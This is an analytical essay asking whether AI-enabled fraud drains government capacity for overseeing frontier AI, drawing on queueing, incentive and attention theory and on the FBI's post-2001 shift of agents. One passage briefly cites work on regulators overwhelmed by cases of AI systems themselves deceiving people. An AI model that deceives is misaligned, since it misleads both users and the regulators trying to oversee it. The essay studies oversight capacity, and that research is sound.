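# Does AI-enabled fraud leave governments less able to oversee frontier AI?

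## The argument, its counterargument and the institutions involved

Police forces and regulators have to deal with people who use artificial intelligence (AI) to defraud others, while a handful of newer public bodies examine the companies that build the most capable AI systems. One view is that fraud will take up so much staff, expertise and political attention that governments will oversee those companies badly. The opposing view is that fighting fraud gives governments skills and legal powers that they can also use to oversee the companies.

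### What the two jobs look like

In a case that became public in February 2024, an employee of a multinational engineering firm in Hong Kong joined what looked like a routine video call with senior executives. According to *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026), the faces and voices matched his colleagues', but all of them were fake, and the stolen money was beyond recovery by the time anyone noticed. The paper puts the loss at 25 million Hong Kong dollars, or about $3.2 million. That is probably too low, because the CNN headline it cites gives $25 million, as does Straight Arrow News' *Can law enforcement catch up to AI scams?*, which attributes the figure to the Hong Kong police. The police, who also announced several arrests, had a familiar kind of job, with a victim, missing money and suspects to find.

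The European Union's AI Act gives officials a very different job, which is to decide whether a new general-purpose AI model carries "systemic risk". Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that the law presumes it does if the developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it. A model can also qualify if evaluations show "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission designates it. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Counting operations is easy, but Caputo points out that the training threshold may miss the gains developers now get from "reasoning", in which a model does more computation while it works on an answer. Officials therefore need to understand how the developer built the model and what it can do before anyone has lost money or filed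 a complaint.

A similar contrast already exists in the regulation of online falsehoods. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) compares Singapore's law on false statements, under which officials regularly issue small correction orders, with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which regulators open fewer investigations but may need extensive information about how a whole platform works.

### Terms and institutions

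AI-enabled fraud is deception for gain in which AI produces the message, voice, image, identity or targeting. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a broader category that also includes blackmail and the manipulation of beliefs. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a small number of developers build. Frontier AI oversight is the public work of testing those models, setting duties for their developers and enforcing those duties.

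Crowding out occurs when an increase in one task causes less of another task to be done than would otherwise have been done. A testing institute can grow every year and still be crowded out, if it would have grown faster without the fraud. It can also shrink for reasons unrelated to fraud, such as a new government that dislikes regulation.

"Bandwidth" here means the staff time, specialist skill and political attention an institution has for its tasks. These can run short in different ways. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (2026) describes a shortage of staff time, which it calls "capacity overload". Governments sized their cybersecurity units for the volume of attacks before AI, so even competent staff cannot keep up with the present load. False alarms from AI detection tools take up more of their time. Such a shortage usually shows up as a growing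 backlog of unfinished cases, and can usually be fixed with money for more staff.

Money helps more slowly when police lack skills, because hiring more officers would change little if they weren't trained to spot AI or computer crimes. Two interviewees in Axios' *AI is reinventing crime and cops aren't ready* (2025) say that few police academies teach cadets to do this, which leaves enforcement to federal authorities.

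More funding cannot increase the attention that legislators and ministers have to give. Their attention can also lapse for reasons unrelated to fraud. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites a finding that early policy attention to AI safety is vulnerable to complacency once governments have taken their first actions. Attributing a loss of interest in frontier AI to fraud therefore requires ruling out this complacency.

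Several types of institution hold some of this bandwidth:

| Institution | What it does |
|---|---|
| Police and prosecutors | Investigate particular frauds and bring suspects to court |
| Complaint centres, such as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center | Collect victims' reports and publish yearly counts |
| Consumer-protection and financial regulators, such as the US Federal Trade Commission | Act against companies that deceive customers or fail to protect them |
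| The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Test frontier models; CAISI sits within the standards agency NIST |
| The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission | Enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models |
| Legislatures | Write the duties, grant the powers and vote the money |

Detectives who trace stolen money cannot switch to testing whether a model can attack computer networks. Police and testing institutes therefore compete, if at all, over budgets and the few people who understand machine learning. Legislatures are the clearest example of a single institution that deals with both fraud and frontier AI.

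### The argument in four premises

The argument that fraud weakens frontier AI oversight needs all of the following:

1. AI raises the amount of fraud and disorder that authorities must handle.
2. That work draws on a shared pool of staff, money, skill or attention that could go either to fraud or to frontier AI oversight.
3. Budgets do not grow fast enough for both tasks. Economists call a budget "binding" when the limit is already reached, so that more of one task means less of another.
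4. Institutions that have to choose cut frontier AI oversight.

There is a fair amount of evidence that the workload is growing, though it is weaker than the headline losses suggest. According to Vixio's *Interpol Highlights AI Fraud Threat as Regulators Focus on Legitimate Use* (2026), Interpol put worldwide losses to financial fraud at $442 billion in 2025 and judged that fraud was outpacing regulators and police. But that sum includes fraud that did not involve AI. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives a figure more specific to AI. It reports that about 4,400 investment-fraud complaints in the FBI's 2025 data mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million. One type of cryptocurrency fraud alone brought about 62,000 complaints that year, so the complaints that mention AI are a small share, although victims often cannot tell whether AI was involved.

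Fraud also does not always rise. Jagtiani and colleagues cite British figures showing that the number of cases in which victims were tricked into making payments themselves fell by 20 percent in 2024, after banks had invested in systems that interrupt suspicious transfers.

Legal uses of AI can also add to government offices' workload. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 cases in which officials or reputable outside sources attributed a surge in requests to AI, mostly because the public can now produce long, legally literate text at almost no cost. Ten of the cases concerned regulatory complaints. These cases widen the premise beyond crime, but Schmitz and colleagues call the effects so far "moderate" and make no causal claim. Their method also selects for cases in which somebody had already blamed AI.

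The shared pool looks to me like the most doubtful premise, at least as a general claim. Caputo describes frontier rules as a layer on top of the rules for particular sectors, such as housing and consumer protection, which lets the older regulators stay with what they know. Where governments keep the layers apart, a surge of fraud cases at the consumer regulator does not directly add to the model testers' work. Frontier oversight may also need far fewer people than fraud enforcement. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* compared AI governance bodies to judges, whom nobody holds responsible for crimes, and wrote that in almost all cases such a body requires some other actor to address the risk. If so, a government could protect frontier oversight at little expense. But a small office is also easily weakened, and lending three engineers to a fraud unit may be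 a serious loss for the testers while adding little to the police's capacity.

Writers on AI governance have long doubted that budgets will keep pace. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) warned that public regulation moves much more slowly than AI and that governments have limited funds to catch up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that institutions can improve and still fall behind. Ball (2025) gives the best concrete example in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*: Congress has often backed US export controls on AI chips across party lines, yet it has not given the bureau that enforces them enough money to do so properly. This shows that political support does not guarantee funding, but it is not evidence that fraud caused the shortfall.

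Offices under pressure can also cope without new money. In 14 of the cases Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments made requests harder to submit, and in 21 they adopted their own AI tools. Jagtiani and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank that reviews 800 fraud alerts a day at 15 minutes each, or 200 hours of work. With an AI assistant, the bank reviews fewer than 400 alerts at 9 minutes each, or under 60 hours. The example relies on a software vendor's figures and is probably optimistic, but even half that saving would considerably help an office constrained by its budget.

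South Korea's record on sexual deepfakes shows how hard it is to interpret such changes from outside. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* reports that police apprehended 387 suspects in the first nine months of 2024, compared with about 16 arrests in the preceding three years. Enforcement can therefore expand quickly, but the arrest figures don't show whether the extra officers were new or came from other work, and the argument depends on which it was.

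Governments might plausibly put fraud ahead of frontier oversight because fraud victims complain, newspapers report their losses, and the law often requires an office to respond, while nobody complains when a frontier model goes untested. But a frightening incident could turn governments' attention to frontier AI, even if they respond unwisely. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a scenario in which terrorists use AI in a serious attack, and the US government panics and bars all new models from general release.

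### The counterargument

The case for the opposite conclusion also has four parts:

1. Fraud work teaches investigators and regulators how AI systems behave and how people misuse them.
2. It produces court rulings and legal powers.
3. It attracts money and public support.
4. These gains carry over, which means that governments can use them in frontier AI oversight.

An early source of this view is *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which treats extreme and lesser AI risks as connected and concludes that work on the extreme ones should not be the only priority. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise applies one framework to election manipulation, cyberattacks and loss of control to AI decision-makers. It proposes defences including tools that detect AI-generated content and shared incident reporting. A government that builds a reporting system for scams at least gains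 experience it may need for more serious incidents.

There are signs that fraud generates demands for new government capacity. ITPro's *Law enforcement needs to fight fire with fire on AI threats* reports that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, called for an AI Crime Taskforce within the National Crime Agency. That call may not lead to a taskforce, and a unit that disrupts criminal groups would not necessarily be good at testing AI models.

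The counterargument is weakest where it assumes that what governments learn from fraud cases carries over to overseeing frontier AI. Learning to recognise a cloned voice teaches an investigator little about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Rulings against fraudsters concern what users did, and may not settle what developers are responsible for. Experience of demanding records from technology companies seems more likely to transfer. A wave of fraud also takes staff away immediately, while training and precedent take years to become useful, so the argument and the counterargument can both be true of the same government at different times.

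### Where the argument comes from

Ball supplies about half of the argument. He is responding to people who want the law to regulate harmful uses of AI but not its development. He imagines AI agents committing 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If the law regulated only use, the police would have to respond to each fraud, while the model's developer need not face any consequences and would have little or no obligation to prevent the next day's frauds. Ball thinks this is inefficient, because the developer could stop many cases at once, and unjust, because taxpayers bear the cost. He still expects enforcement after the fact to remain the main way of policing illegal conduct.

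Ball's order of causes differs from that of the four premises, however. In his example, lawmakers have already chosen to leave developers alone, and the flood of cases follows. In the crowding-out argument, the flood comes first and weakens oversight of developers. A country with overloaded police and lightly supervised developers would fit either account. Ball also argues that because so few firms build frontier systems, the law can provide a reasonable view of them without a massive near-term increase in state capacity. And if rules for developers did prevent fraud, they would reduce the police workload, which would give an overloaded government a reason to spend more on frontier oversight.

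*AI Deception* (2025) comes closer to describing the whole chain. It has a short passage on regulators who face a flood of ambiguous cases, fall behind, and end up giving high-risk AI systems little scrutiny. But those cases involve deception by AI systems themselves, while the argument about fraud concerns people who use AI to deceive.

Kasirzadeh (2024) presents a related theory in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, which contrasts a sudden catastrophe with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger brings it down. Fraud and manipulation could be among those disruptions. But a society can become fragile without any regulator dropping one task for another, so evidence for her hypothesis would not establish crowding out. The four-premise version is best treated as a reconstruction from these partial statements. A fuller statement may exist,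 but none has turned up.

### Why a direct test is hard

An ideal study would compare many governments, some of which had a sudden rise in AI-enabled fraud for reasons unrelated to frontier AI, and measure how much frontier AI oversight each did afterwards. Too few governments have a frontier oversight body for such a study. The United States set up its testing institute only in 2023, and these bodies are small compared with the agencies that handle fraud. Their output is also hard to measure. Researchers can count the models an institute has tested, but they cannot tell from the count whether the tests would have caught a dangerous one.

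A simple correlation between fraud cases and oversight budgets would be misleading even with better data. More capable AI gives fraudsters better tools and also makes governments more worried about frontier models, so the two may rise together even while work on each takes resources from the other.

Researchers must rely on indirect evidence instead. Economic theory can identify the conditions under which one task displaces another. When governments have moved investigators from one threat to another, economists can estimate the effect on the work they left, often by difference-in-differences, which compares changes in a strongly affected group with changes in a weakly affected one. Studies of overloaded regulators show which duties they neglect as caseloads grow, and agency records show the size of the fraud workload relative to the staff available for frontier AI. Legislative records and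 survey experiments provide evidence about political attention, including the reverse worry that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Researchers can also use case histories to trace whether a skill or ruling from fraud enforcement ever reached the oversight of AI developers. Most of this evidence comes from offices that handle thousands of cases and receive regular complaints, and a body that oversees a few companies may respond to pressure quite differently.

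## Theory: when a rise in fraud takes resources from frontier oversight

### An office with 50 staff

Suppose a government office employs 50 people, 40 on fraud and 10 on frontier AI. Fraud work then grows by 20 percent, the budget stays the same, and the head of the office gives fraud priority. Fraud now needs 48 people, so only 2 remain for frontier AI. The frontier team shrinks by 80 percent because the fraud team was four times as large and every extra fraud post comes out of the frontier team. If fraud work grew by 25 percent, nobody would be left on frontier AI.

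This result depends on assumptions that may not hold in a real office. The table changes them one at a time.

| What changes | Staff on fraud | Staff on frontier AI | Change in frontier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (shared pool, fixed budget, fraud first) | 48 | 2 | −80% |
| The two teams have separate budgets | 40 | 10 | None |
| The budget grows by 16%, to 58 staff | 48 | 10 | None |
| Tools make fraud staff 20% more productive | 40 | 10 | None |
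| The head spreads the shortage evenly | 41.4 | 8.6 | −14% |

Separate budgets protect the frontier team but leave fraud victims worse off, because 40 people now have to do fraud work that needs 48, and a sixth of it goes undone. The larger budget and the better tools each avoid any loss. Four new staff combined with a 10 percent gain in productivity would also be enough. In the last row, the two kinds of work still share staff and the budget is still too small, but each task gets 86 percent of the staff it needs, so the damage to frontier work is fairly small.

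So modest growth in a large task, such as fighting fraud, threatens a small one, such as frontier oversight, only if they draw on the same resources and the budget is too small to cover both. The damage is severe only if the large task also takes priority.

The risk to the frontier team is greater when the fraud team is much larger. If 400 people worked on fraud and 10 on frontier AI, a 2.5 percent increase in fraud work would be enough to occupy the whole frontier team. But moving that team to fraud would help little if the increase were larger. A 20 percent increase would leave the office 80 people short on fraud, and closing the frontier team would only reduce the shortage to 70. A manager who compared those numbers would probably leave the frontier team alone, but might never compare them if the engineers were lent out one at a time.

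The example also treats staff as interchangeable. If only three of the ten frontier specialists could do useful fraud work, the office could not gain by moving more than three.

Federal Reserve bank examiners are an example of a shared pool. Liberty Street Economics' *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (2016) estimates that large banks received 65 percent more of the examiners' attention after the 2008 financial crisis, while small banks received 19 percent less. When banks in a Federal Reserve district became distressed, examiners took time from small banks and kept their hours on large ones unchanged. This supports the idea that tasks in a shared pool displace each other, but the examiners took time from the banks whose failure would do the least damage to the financial system. An office that ranked its work in the same way might protect frontier AI oversight and let small fraud cases wait.

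### How backlogs grow

Frontier work can also suffer without anyone changing jobs, if the office simply falls behind. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random, one team handles them in turn, and the time each case needs also varies at random. The average time from a case's arrival to its completion is then:

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity and arrivals are both measured in cases per week. If a team can finish 10 cases a week and receives 8, the average case takes half a week. If arrivals rise by 19 percent, to 9.5, the average time quadruples to two weeks, because the team has little spare time to catch up after a busy week. The backlog, which equals arrivals multiplied by the average time, grows from 4 open cases to 19. Once arrivals reach 10, the formula no longer applies and the backlog grows without limit.

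A surge that overwhelms one office may therefore be barely noticeable in another. If the same team had been receiving 2 cases a week, an extra 1.5 would have lengthened the average time by only 23 percent. An office near its limit can also recover with a fairly modest increase in capacity. With 9.5 cases arriving each week, the team would need capacity for 11.5, or 15 percent more than it had, to bring the average time back to half a week.

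The model's results are more worrying when one kind of work has priority. Suppose the team can complete 10 tasks a week, receives 8 fraud cases and 1 frontier task a week, and sets aside the frontier task whenever a fraud case comes in. Fraud cases take half a week on average, while frontier tasks take five weeks. If fraud arrivals rise from 8 to 8.5 a week, fraud cases take two-thirds of a week and frontier tasks take more than 13 weeks. Fraud victims would hardly notice the longer wait, but a developer might well release its AI model before the team had finished testing it.

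This version of the model unrealistically assumes that a frontier task needs no more work than a fraud case. It also omits ways that real offices shorten the queue, such as closing weak complaints unread. The more important limitation is that much frontier oversight is never in a queue. A fraud report stays on file until someone deals with it, but there is no file for an inspection that nobody has planned, so an office could cut its inspections heavily and show no backlog in frontier work.

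### Complaints and inspections

Political scientists have studied a similar difference in how the US Congress supervises government agencies. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, called the two methods "police patrols" and "fire alarms". In police-patrol oversight, legislators do the work of watching an agency themselves. In fire-alarm oversight, they wait for people with inside knowledge or a stake in the agency's decisions to report a problem. According to Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, the argument was meant to show that Congress could keep control of agencies without much direct monitoring. Interest groups would raise the alarm, and agencies would avoid some misconduct because they expected this.

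The theory's reasoning applies fairly well to agencies that supervise companies, although it was not originally about them. Victims report fraud themselves, while officials have to search for dangerous capabilities in frontier models.

Proposals for frontier oversight and the laws already in force both rely heavily on officials examining what developers do. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends that regulators closely oversee how developers comply with broad safety principles, and suggests that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that authorities in the EU can demand documents and datasets, make unannounced visits and, under certain conditions, read a system's source code. The EU AI Office has similar powers over providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. But officials decide whether to use these powers,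 so a busy office can put off using them without missing a deadline.

*Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) explains that a legislator can learn about an agency without monitoring it directly, either from the agency's own reports or from a knowledgeable third party. The agency has the best information but may be reluctant to share it. A third party spares the legislator the work of monitoring but may have its own reasons to mislead. Both sources exist for frontier AI, since developers report on their own models and employees or outside researchers can raise concerns. EU law protects whistleblowers who report breaches of the AI Act, which makes reporting less risky.

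An alarm is useful only if officials have a reason to believe it. Bawn lists three things that can make a source credible: it has taken an action that requires sacrifice, it faces a penalty for lying, or its interests are known to match those of the person it informs. An employee who risks a career to report a safety problem meets the first condition. A competitor who complains about a rival's model may meet none of them. Bawn also contrasts organised groups, which already understand an agency's decisions, with unorganised ones, which must work to find out what those decisions mean. Fraud victims are mostly unorganised, but missing money takes little effort to understand. Members of the public who might suffer from a badly tested model are also unorganised, and they have little chance of learning that a test was missing.

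Complaints give fraud an advantage over frontier oversight partly because of how the law is designed. *From Principles to Rules* suggests that developers might have to submit a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough, before they deploy a frontier model. If the law also made them wait for the regulator's answer, developers would have a reason to complain about delays. They would press the regulator to do the work, though they would push more for speed than for care.

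### Rewards for work that managers can count

Complaints affect which tasks reach an office, while rewards affect how its staff divide their time among those tasks. Rewards can lead staff to favour fraud work even when the number of frauds isn't rising.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who wants a worker to divide limited attention between several tasks. The employer can't observe effort and has to rely on measures of the results, some accurate and others poor or missing. In one of their examples, teachers paid according to test scores may spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on encouraging curiosity or teaching pupils to write well.

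Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme result concerns a contractor who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail. They assume that the contractor can shift attention freely between the two, will do some work without a bonus, and produces nothing of value without some attention to detail. A contractor on a fixed fee doesn't mind how the hours are divided, so is willing to divide them as the owner wishes. Even a small bonus for finishing on time makes an hour spent on speed pay better than an hour spent on detail, so the contractor stops attending to detail. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor is happy to take risks.

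In a less extreme version, the two tasks compete only partly. Let *F* be the value of an extra hour of fraud work, *A* the value of an extra hour of frontier work, and *k* the number of frontier hours that each extra fraud hour displaces. If managers can't measure frontier work at all, the best reward for fraud results has the same sign as:

*F* − *kA*

If an hour on frontier AI is worth twice as much as an hour on fraud, and each extra hour on fraud displaces half an hour of frontier work, the value gained equals the value lost. The office should therefore offer no special reward for fraud results, even though fraud work is useful and easy to measure.

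The same formula covers the counterargument that fraud work builds skills for frontier oversight. If what staff learn from fraud cases makes frontier work easier, *k* is negative. Rewarding fraud results then increases both kinds of work, and managers should reward those results more strongly than they would if fraud were their only concern. The two sides disagree largely about the sign of *k*, which may well differ between frontier tasks.

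*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber, 2009) argues that a theory of incentive pay applies to public officials, even though they rarely receive a bonus for each case they close, because legislators and presidents reward and punish whole agencies. They can call an agency's head to an unpleasant hearing, change its budget or alter its powers. Biber predicts that agencies will do too little towards goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with easily measured ones. This can happen even when an agency's staff share the legislature's goals, as long as the legislature can't be sure of that and has to judge them by results. Biber also notes that public rewards are much less finely tuned than private ones, so the effect on an office is probably weaker than in the contractor example.

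Outsiders can judge work against fraud much more easily than frontier oversight. A fraud unit can report arrests, cases closed and money returned. A year without a disaster shows little about the quality of frontier testing, and even a disaster may not show much. Liberty Street Economics makes a similar point about banks, noting that when one fails, outsiders can rarely tell whether the supervisors made a mistake or the bank was unlucky. A testing body could publish the number of models it has examined, but that would reward quick tests over thorough ones, the same problem that arises with test scores.

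Holmstrom and Milgrom mainly recommend giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the others to someone else. They also recommend tighter limits on outside activities for people whose results are hard to measure. In the office of 50, this means a separate frontier team whose members the head may not lend to the fraud unit. This gives the same protection as separate budgets but for a different reason, since it would be worth having even without a staff shortage.

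Biber is more cautious about separation because splitting an agency is often impractical. A second agency could instead comment on the first one's performance, or be given the power to block decisions that neglect a goal. Blocking is more effective than commenting but leads to more disputes and litigation. Elected officials could also take back the important decisions, but they delegated them to save their own time.

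### Limited political attention

Legislators and ministers help set budgets and rewards, and their attention is limited. In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, Zhu (1992) presents a "zero-sum" theory in which one issue can gain public attention only if others lose it. An American network newscast of the time had about 22 minutes for news, enough for 12 to 15 stories, and a newspaper's front page had room for a similar number or fewer. Even when surveys let people name as many important problems as they liked, the average respondent could name no more than four or five. Politicians face the same limits and, according to a writer Zhu quotes, often prefer to handle one problem at a time.

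The theory also gives a reason why fraud might win the competition. Zhu draws on earlier work suggesting that people deal first with problems that affect them directly and have little concern left for anything else. Losing one's savings is such a problem, while the quality of a model evaluation is remote from most voters' lives.

In Zhu's model, public concern about an issue rises as news about it attracts people who were worried about something else, and falls as news about other issues draws people away. He tested the model with 16 opinion polls and counts of stories in *The New York Times* and on three television networks between June 1990 and April 1991. He studied three issues (the federal budget deficit, the Gulf War and the recession), so there were six possible effects of news about one issue on concern about another.

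As Zhu expected, the deficit and the war competed for public attention. Deficit news drew attention away from the war around the time of a government shutdown in October 1990, and war news drew attention away from the deficit when Iraq invaded Kuwait and again as the allies built up their forces. But news about either the deficit or the war made people more worried about the recession. Zhu's explanation is that reporters often discussed what these events would do to the economy.

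Zhu counts four of the six effects as support for the theory, which is generous, because two of the four were statistically insignificant and both effects that contradicted the theory were significant. There were also fewer polls than the 48 weeks in the analysis, so he filled the gaps by assuming that opinion moved in a straight line between polls. *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0* (2022), published by CCR, the research centre Zhu directs, offers some later support. It reports on a study of 60 years of American public concerns in which competition between issues was more common than cooperation or simple coexistence. Zhu co-wrote that study, so it is not an independent check.

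The exception may matter more than the rule for fraud and frontier AI. Voice-cloning scams compete with frontier AI for hearings and time if legislators think of them as a crime problem. But if legislators think of them as an AI problem, each new scam may remind them that they haven't dealt with the companies that build the models, just as war news reminded people of the recession. They may also respond by passing a law against scams and then feel that they have dealt with AI.

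*The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) applies the idea of scarce attention to government as a whole. Policymakers receive far more information about problems than they can use and must ignore most of it. In the "punctuated equilibrium" theory associated with Jones and Baumgartner's work, policy barely changes for long periods and then changes abruptly when an issue gets attention. Fraud might therefore delay action on frontier AI without reducing how much governments eventually do. The delay could still do harm if models become dangerous in the meantime, or if officials then write the rules in a hurry.

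*Baumgartner and Jones' newest book*, from the University of Texas, describes a "paradox of search" in their later work, in which policymakers who don't look for problems won't find them, while those who search thoroughly will almost certainly find new ones, each of which could lead to another government programme. Frontier testing is a form of search. An office that cuts its tests will have fewer alarming results to show the legislature, which weakens its case for more money the following year. A fraud unit that shrinks doesn't lose its evidence in the same way, because complaints keep arriving.

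### Crises that enlarge government

The models so far start from a limit on staff or attention. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs described how crises can raise such limits. By his account, the American public demanded action during the world wars and the Great Depression, and the federal government responded by taking on new powers and spending more. It reversed some of this after each emergency but stayed larger than it would otherwise have been. Higgs called this a ratchet and thought it was bad, but someone who wants more frontier oversight could see it as an opportunity.

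A fraud emergency might bring 20 new staff to the office of 50. If 10 of them leave once it is over, the office has 60 people. If fraud still needs 48, 12 are left for frontier AI, which is 20 percent more than the original 10. Under a fixed budget, the same surge caused an 80 percent cut.

This is hard to apply to AI-enabled fraud for two reasons. A ratchet can enlarge a government without enlarging every part of it, and legislators who vote money for a fraud emergency may forbid its use for anything else. Fraud also may not be a crisis in Higgs's sense. Wars and depressions affect a whole country at once, while fraud causes many separate losses, which governments can tolerate for years. Higgs himself did not think emergencies were enough to make government grow. The federal government largely resisted demands to expand during the depression of the 1890s, which he attributed to the prevailing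 beliefs about government.

### Predictions and contrary evidence

Each of these models leads to a prediction about fraud and frontier AI that could turn out to be wrong.

| Model | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared pool, fixed budget, fraud first | As fraud work grows, the office moves staff out of frontier AI, and the smaller team loses the larger share | The office lets fraud cases wait or cuts some third task, and keeps its frontier staff |
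| Queue with priority for fraud | Frontier tasks slow down sharply once the team is close to full capacity, and very little before that | Fraud arrivals rise in a team near capacity, with the same staff and methods, and frontier tasks take no longer |
| Complaint-driven oversight | Inspections decline as fraud complaints rise, then recover after a visible AI incident or a whistleblower's report | Inspections hold steady through a surge of complaints, although no rule reserves staff for them |
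| Multitask model | Frontier work declines when ministers start to reward fraud results, even if fraud itself is not rising | Staff who do both jobs do as much frontier work as before, or more |
| Zero-sum attention | Legislators spend less time on frontier AI after fraud gets more news coverage | Hearings and bills on both subjects increase together |
| Punctuated equilibrium | Governments neglect frontier AI for a long time and then act abruptly | Governments adjust their rules steadily as evidence about the models accumulates |
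| Crisis-driven growth | A fraud emergency increases total staff, and part of the increase remains afterwards | Budgets stay flat during the surge, or return fully to their old path |

A fall in frontier testing after a surge in fraud would fit several of the rows, so researchers also need to know why testing fell. Timesheets could show whether the testers had moved to fraud work, and budget records could show whether the office had asked for more money and been refused. If a new performance target came in before the surge, the multitask model would be the better explanation. If the testers left for better-paid jobs at AI companies, the fall would not be evidence for any of the models.

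## Natural experiments: investigators moved from one threat to another

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI had far more terrorism work and very few extra agents to do it. Economists treat such an event as a natural experiment because it changed what the bureau did for reasons unrelated to fraud. If fraud investigations fell afterwards, the attacks are a more likely cause than a sudden drop in fraud.

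### The FBI's plan and what its agents did

In May 2002 the FBI made counterterrorism and counterintelligence its top two priorities, and its director moved more than 500 agents out of ordinary criminal work. The fullest account of the effects is *The External Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization Efforts* (2005), an audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. It compares fiscal year 2000, which ended before the September 11 attacks, with fiscal year 2004. Over that period field agent positions rose only from 9,138 to 9,276, while terrorism-related positions rose by 1,013, so most of the new terrorism positions had to come from criminal work.

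The audit distinguishes the positions the FBI planned from the time its agents spent on each kind of crime. "Traditional crime" here covers drugs, organised crime, violent crime, white-collar crime and civil rights offences. White-collar crime includes fraud and public corruption.

| | Planned, 2000 | Working, 2000 | Planned, 2004 | Working, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traditional crime | 6,896 | 6,664 | 5,753 | 4,474 |
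| White-collar crime alone | 2,460 | 2,385 | 2,342 | 1,882 |

The number of agents working on traditional crime fell by 2,190, or a third. Planned cuts explain 1,143 of these, and a widening gap between the plan and what field offices did explains the other 1,047. Planned cuts explain even less of the drop in white-collar crime work, where the FBI cut positions by only 5 percent but the number of agents doing the work fell by 21 percent.

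FBI officials told the auditors that headquarters had ordered field offices to address every terrorism-related matter. A local manager with a new lead and no spare agent had to take someone off another case, regardless of the staffing plan. This closely resembles the priority queue described earlier, with terrorism in place of fraud.

The watchdog's previous audit, *The Internal Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization*, shows that the missing agents went to terrorism work. In fiscal 2003 the FBI funded 2,811 agents for terrorism but used 3,656, or 845 more than planned. It used 879 fewer than planned on other crime. The two differences are nearly equal, as expected if both kinds of work draw on the same pool of agents.

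A frontier testing team with its own posts could lose people in the same way. The FBI's records suggest that even money reserved for one purpose can be spent on others. Since 1997 a special account had reimbursed the FBI for work on health care fraud. In 2004 the account paid for 420 agents, but the Inspector General found only 377 doing that work. After a similar finding, the FBI searched its records for other costs it could attribute to health care fraud. It later gave the auditors evidence that it had put more effort into this work in 2005.

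### The frauds that lost their investigators

The cuts fell very unevenly across financial crime. These are the numbers of agents working on each type in the two years:

| Type of case | 2000 | 2004 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank fraud under $100,000 | 111 | 20 | −82% |
| Telemarketing fraud | 60 | 16 | −74% |
| Other wire and mail fraud | 244 | 165 | −32% |
| Bank fraud of $100,000 or more | 287 | 243 | −15% |
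| Health care fraud | 418 | 377 | −10% |
| Corporate fraud | 159 | 258 | +62% |
| All financial crime | 1,641 | 1,335 | −19% |

Excluding health care and corporate fraud, the FBI's top two priorities in financial crime, the total fell by 34 percent. So the reserved money may have somewhat protected work on health care fraud, but the high priority of that work could also explain the difference.

In August 2002 the FBI revised its minimum losses for taking a financial case, and most small frauds fell below the new minimums. The Chicago office opened 114 cases of bank fraud under $100,000 in fiscal 2000 and one in 2004. The Phoenix office disbanded its telemarketing fraud task force, although an FBI official there called such fraud a significant problem in Arizona.

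The FBI opened 17,402 financial-crime cases nationwide in 2000 and 10,463 in 2004, a fall of 40 percent. The number of cases fell about twice as steeply as the number of agents, probably because large cases take longer. The corporate fraud figures support this explanation, since the FBI opened fewer of those cases in 2004 than in 2000 despite having 99 more agents on them. Counts of opened cases therefore exaggerate how much effort the FBI withdrew, but they are a fair guide to how many victims saw an investigation begin.

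The agents who remained may also have been less effective. Some federal prosecutors told the auditors that the FBI had moved experienced white-collar investigators to counterterrorism squads, and that the quality of its financial cases had suffered. In August 2004, the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Shift Crimps White-Collar Crime Probes* reported a similar complaint from Justice Department officials, who said fraud investigators were taking on fewer cases and needing longer to finish them. Headcounts don't show this loss of skill. It would matter more in a group of model testers, where one or two people may hold most of the knowledge about a particular kind of test.

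### Who filled the gap

No other agency took over the small bank frauds that the FBI dropped. Federal agencies referred 1,701 fewer bank-fraud matters to prosecutors in 2004 than in 2000, and the FBI accounted for 1,700 of that drop. In health care fraud, the health department's inspector general sent prosecutors 77 more cases, which made up for a third of the FBI's reduction.

Drug enforcement held up much better. The FBI cut its drug referrals by 48 percent, about as steeply as its bank-fraud referrals, but total drug referrals from all agencies fell by only 10 percent. The Drug Enforcement Administration and the firearms bureau both referred more cases, but the total held up mainly because the FBI had supplied only 16 percent of drug referrals in 2000, compared with 81 percent of bank-fraud referrals. The loss to society when an agency turns away from a task depends heavily on whether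 others already do it, and very few public bodies test frontier models.

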